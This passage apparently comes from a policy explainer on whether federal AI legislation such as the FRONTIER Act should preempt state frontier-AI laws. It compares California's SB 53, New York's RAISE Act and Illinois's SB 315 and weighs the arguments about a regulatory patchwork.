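- **Under a ceiling,** the state cannot enforce its rule. The developer pays $3 million, and nobody has to look for the weakness more than once a year.

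Even if Congress set only minimum standards and promised to respect stronger state rules, a court would strike down a state law that made it impossible to obey the federal law or seriously obstructed the federal law's purpose.

### How lawmaking moved to the states

Congress passed no broad law after the 2023 hearings, so state legislators wrote their own. California's SB 1047 failed in 2024, but its successor, SB 53, became law a year later. The New York Senate approved the RAISE Act in June 2025, while Congress was debating whether to stop states from regulating AI at all. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, by the Future of Privacy Forum, and *Toward a Federal Framework*, by CSIS, compare SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

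| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Published safety framework | Required | Required | Required |
| Outside audit | Developer discloses whether it used one | Developer discloses whether it used one | Required |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours (Future of Privacy Forum) or 15 days (CSIS) |
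| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum fine per violation | $1 million | $3 million after the first | $3 million after the first |

All three put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, define catastrophe by the same numerical thresholds as the FRONTIER Act, and shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours when somebody is in immediate danger. New York and Illinois also require large developers to file ownership information.

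Some of the similarity comes from provisions that legislators dropped. Drafts in California and New York required outside evaluators, and New York's also protected whistleblowers. According to CSIS, the most demanding proposals failed, while those that resembled what companies already did became law. None of the three includes a shutdown duty like the one in SB 1047.

### Attempts to stop state laws

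The House voted in May 2025 to stop states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, as part of a large budget bill. The moratorium covered laws that limit, restrict or regulate AI models, AI systems and automated decisions, so it would have applied to a rule on hiring software as well as to SB 53. No federal rules would have replaced them. In the Senate, Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, then abandoned it and proposed removing the moratorium, which the Senate did on 1 July by 99 votes to 1.

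The vote exaggerates the Senate's opposition to preemption. Cruz, the moratorium's leading supporter, voted to remove it once its defeat was clear. The result is good evidence that senators would not override state laws without getting something in return, but weak evidence of how they would vote on a bill combining preemption with federal safety rules.

In December 2025 Trump tried to achieve some of the same result by executive order. The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal money from states with laws the administration considered onerous. A president cannot preempt a state law by order, so the task force has to persuade judges that a law violates the Constitution or conflicts with an existing federal statute. It could argue that a state is regulating business beyond its borders. The Supreme Court made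 that argument harder to win in 2023, when it upheld a California law on pig housing even though nearly all the pork it affected came from other states. The threat to withhold money may influence a poor state more than it influences California.

The White House lacked the power to displace state laws itself, so in March 2026 it recommended that Congress adopt a light federal framework that would displace existing and future state laws the White House considered cumbersome.

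### What the federal drafts would leave to the states

The June draft would have imposed federal duties and barred states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. States could still have regulated how people deploy, sell or use AI, and general laws on civil rights, labour, privacy and defective products would have stayed in force.

Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois, because similar duties would apply nationwide and state attorneys general could help enforce them. The office listed two other California laws as preempted. One makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of the other makes AI companies with more than a million monthly users watermark their output. Roll Call pointed out that the draft itself did not distinguish between federalizing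 a law and preempting it.

Development and deployment are also hard to separate. A state could have required a companion chatbot to tell children that it is not a person, since that rule concerns the product. If the state had also required the company to retrain the model so that it never encouraged self-harm, the company could have argued that this was a rule about development. The Future of Privacy Forum expected courts and regulators to settle such cases one law at a time.

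Brad Carson of ARI said the draft takes the states' floor "and turns it into a federal ceiling", and ARI ran advertisements against preemption in Trahan's home state. LawAI, a research group on law and AI, called the draft the best federal attempt yet to govern frontier AI. It thought the improvised restrictions on Anthropic's Fable that month had shown why the country needed a lawful and open procedure. Both judgements are reasonable, because the draft's federal duties were a real advance but its limits on the states would apply however well those duties worked.

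The FRONTIER Act narrowed the preemption in July. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reports. The sponsors' summary lists the three state frontier laws as the clause's targets, although the word "new" might suggest that existing laws would survive. States could still regulate deployers and users, protect children, and decide what AI their own agencies buy. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI welcomed the narrower wording. ARI still objected that the bill would displace state safeguards.

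The clause would bar states from going beyond the federal rules on the three subjects it covers, so the half-yearly audit in the example would be void. Some developers could also face no audit at all. A well-funded laboratory without revenue would be in the lowest tier, which has no audit duty, and a literal reading of the summary would stop a state from imposing one. State attorneys general could choose to receive developers' reports and sue over violations. This would let states enforce the federal rules if a federal administration lost interest, but they could not improve them.

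In November 2026, proposals in the House moved towards a federal minimum standard that would leave stronger state laws in force. ARI and its allies had asked for this in September, and the Democrats' election victory probably made it easier to offer. Courts would still have to decide which law is stronger. Suppose the federal deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours, and a state allows 15 days but requires a full account of the cause and publishes it. The state's rule is weaker on speed but requires more information. The simplest answer is to compare the duties one at a time and make the developer send a short federal report within 72 hours and a full state report later.

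### Patchwork or experiment

Supporters of a single federal standard argue that a company cannot sensibly follow 50 sets of rules. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors wanted uniform standards to avoid such a patchwork, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), and Obernolte said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road".

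For frontier developers, the differences between the existing state laws are small. If a model escaped on 10 May and its developer understood the incident at once, New York would require a report by 13 May and California by 25 May. One report by 13 May would meet both deadlines. One safety framework could serve New York, California and Illinois, and a developer that arranged an audit for Illinois could disclose it in the other two. Even if every state had such a law and each cost $200,000 a year in legal work, the total would be $10 million, or 2 percent of the $500 million in revenue at which the heaviest duties begin. The three existing laws do not contradict one another, but the cost would be much higher if states adopted rules that did, for example if one required developers to keep records that another required them to delete.

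The patchwork argument is much stronger for a vendor of hiring software. New York City requires a yearly independent bias audit and a published summary. Illinois requires employers to notify applicants when they use AI, and forbids AI that has a discriminatory effect. California requires employers to keep data from automated decisions for four years. At the same $200,000 for each set of rules, a vendor with customers in ten such places would pay $2 million, which is a quarter of revenue for a company that takes in $8 million. Yet the FRONTIER Act would preserve these laws because they concern uses. It would instead preempt the state laws that differ least from one another and affect the richest companies.

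A better argument for federal primacy is that one state's rule for frontier models effectively applies to the whole country. Most leading American developers are based in California, and none is likely to train a separate model for customers in Illinois. Voters in Ohio have no say over the legislature of either state. States also lack access to classified information about weapons, so they cannot test for some of the worst dangers as well as CAISI or the National Security Agency can. These points support a strong federal law and expert federal staff, but they don't justify barring states from requiring an extra audit.

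Some evidence supports leaving states free to experiment. The June draft borrowed most of its frontier duties from the state laws, and CSIS concluded that federal legislators should learn from the states instead of treating them as an obstacle. But the agreement among states is weaker evidence of good policy than it appears. CSIS also found that the same few companies, campaign groups and experts had helped shape nearly all of the laws, so the laws may reflect what was acceptable to all of those participants.

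These experiments are also harder to evaluate than a state minimum wage increase, which economists can study by comparing the state with a neighbour that did not raise its own. Illinois requires outside audits and California does not, but the same handful of developers operate in both. If audits make their models safer, Californians will benefit too, so comparing the two states' accident rates will not reveal the effect. Researchers can still learn from Illinois how much an audit costs, whether enough qualified auditors exist and what they find.
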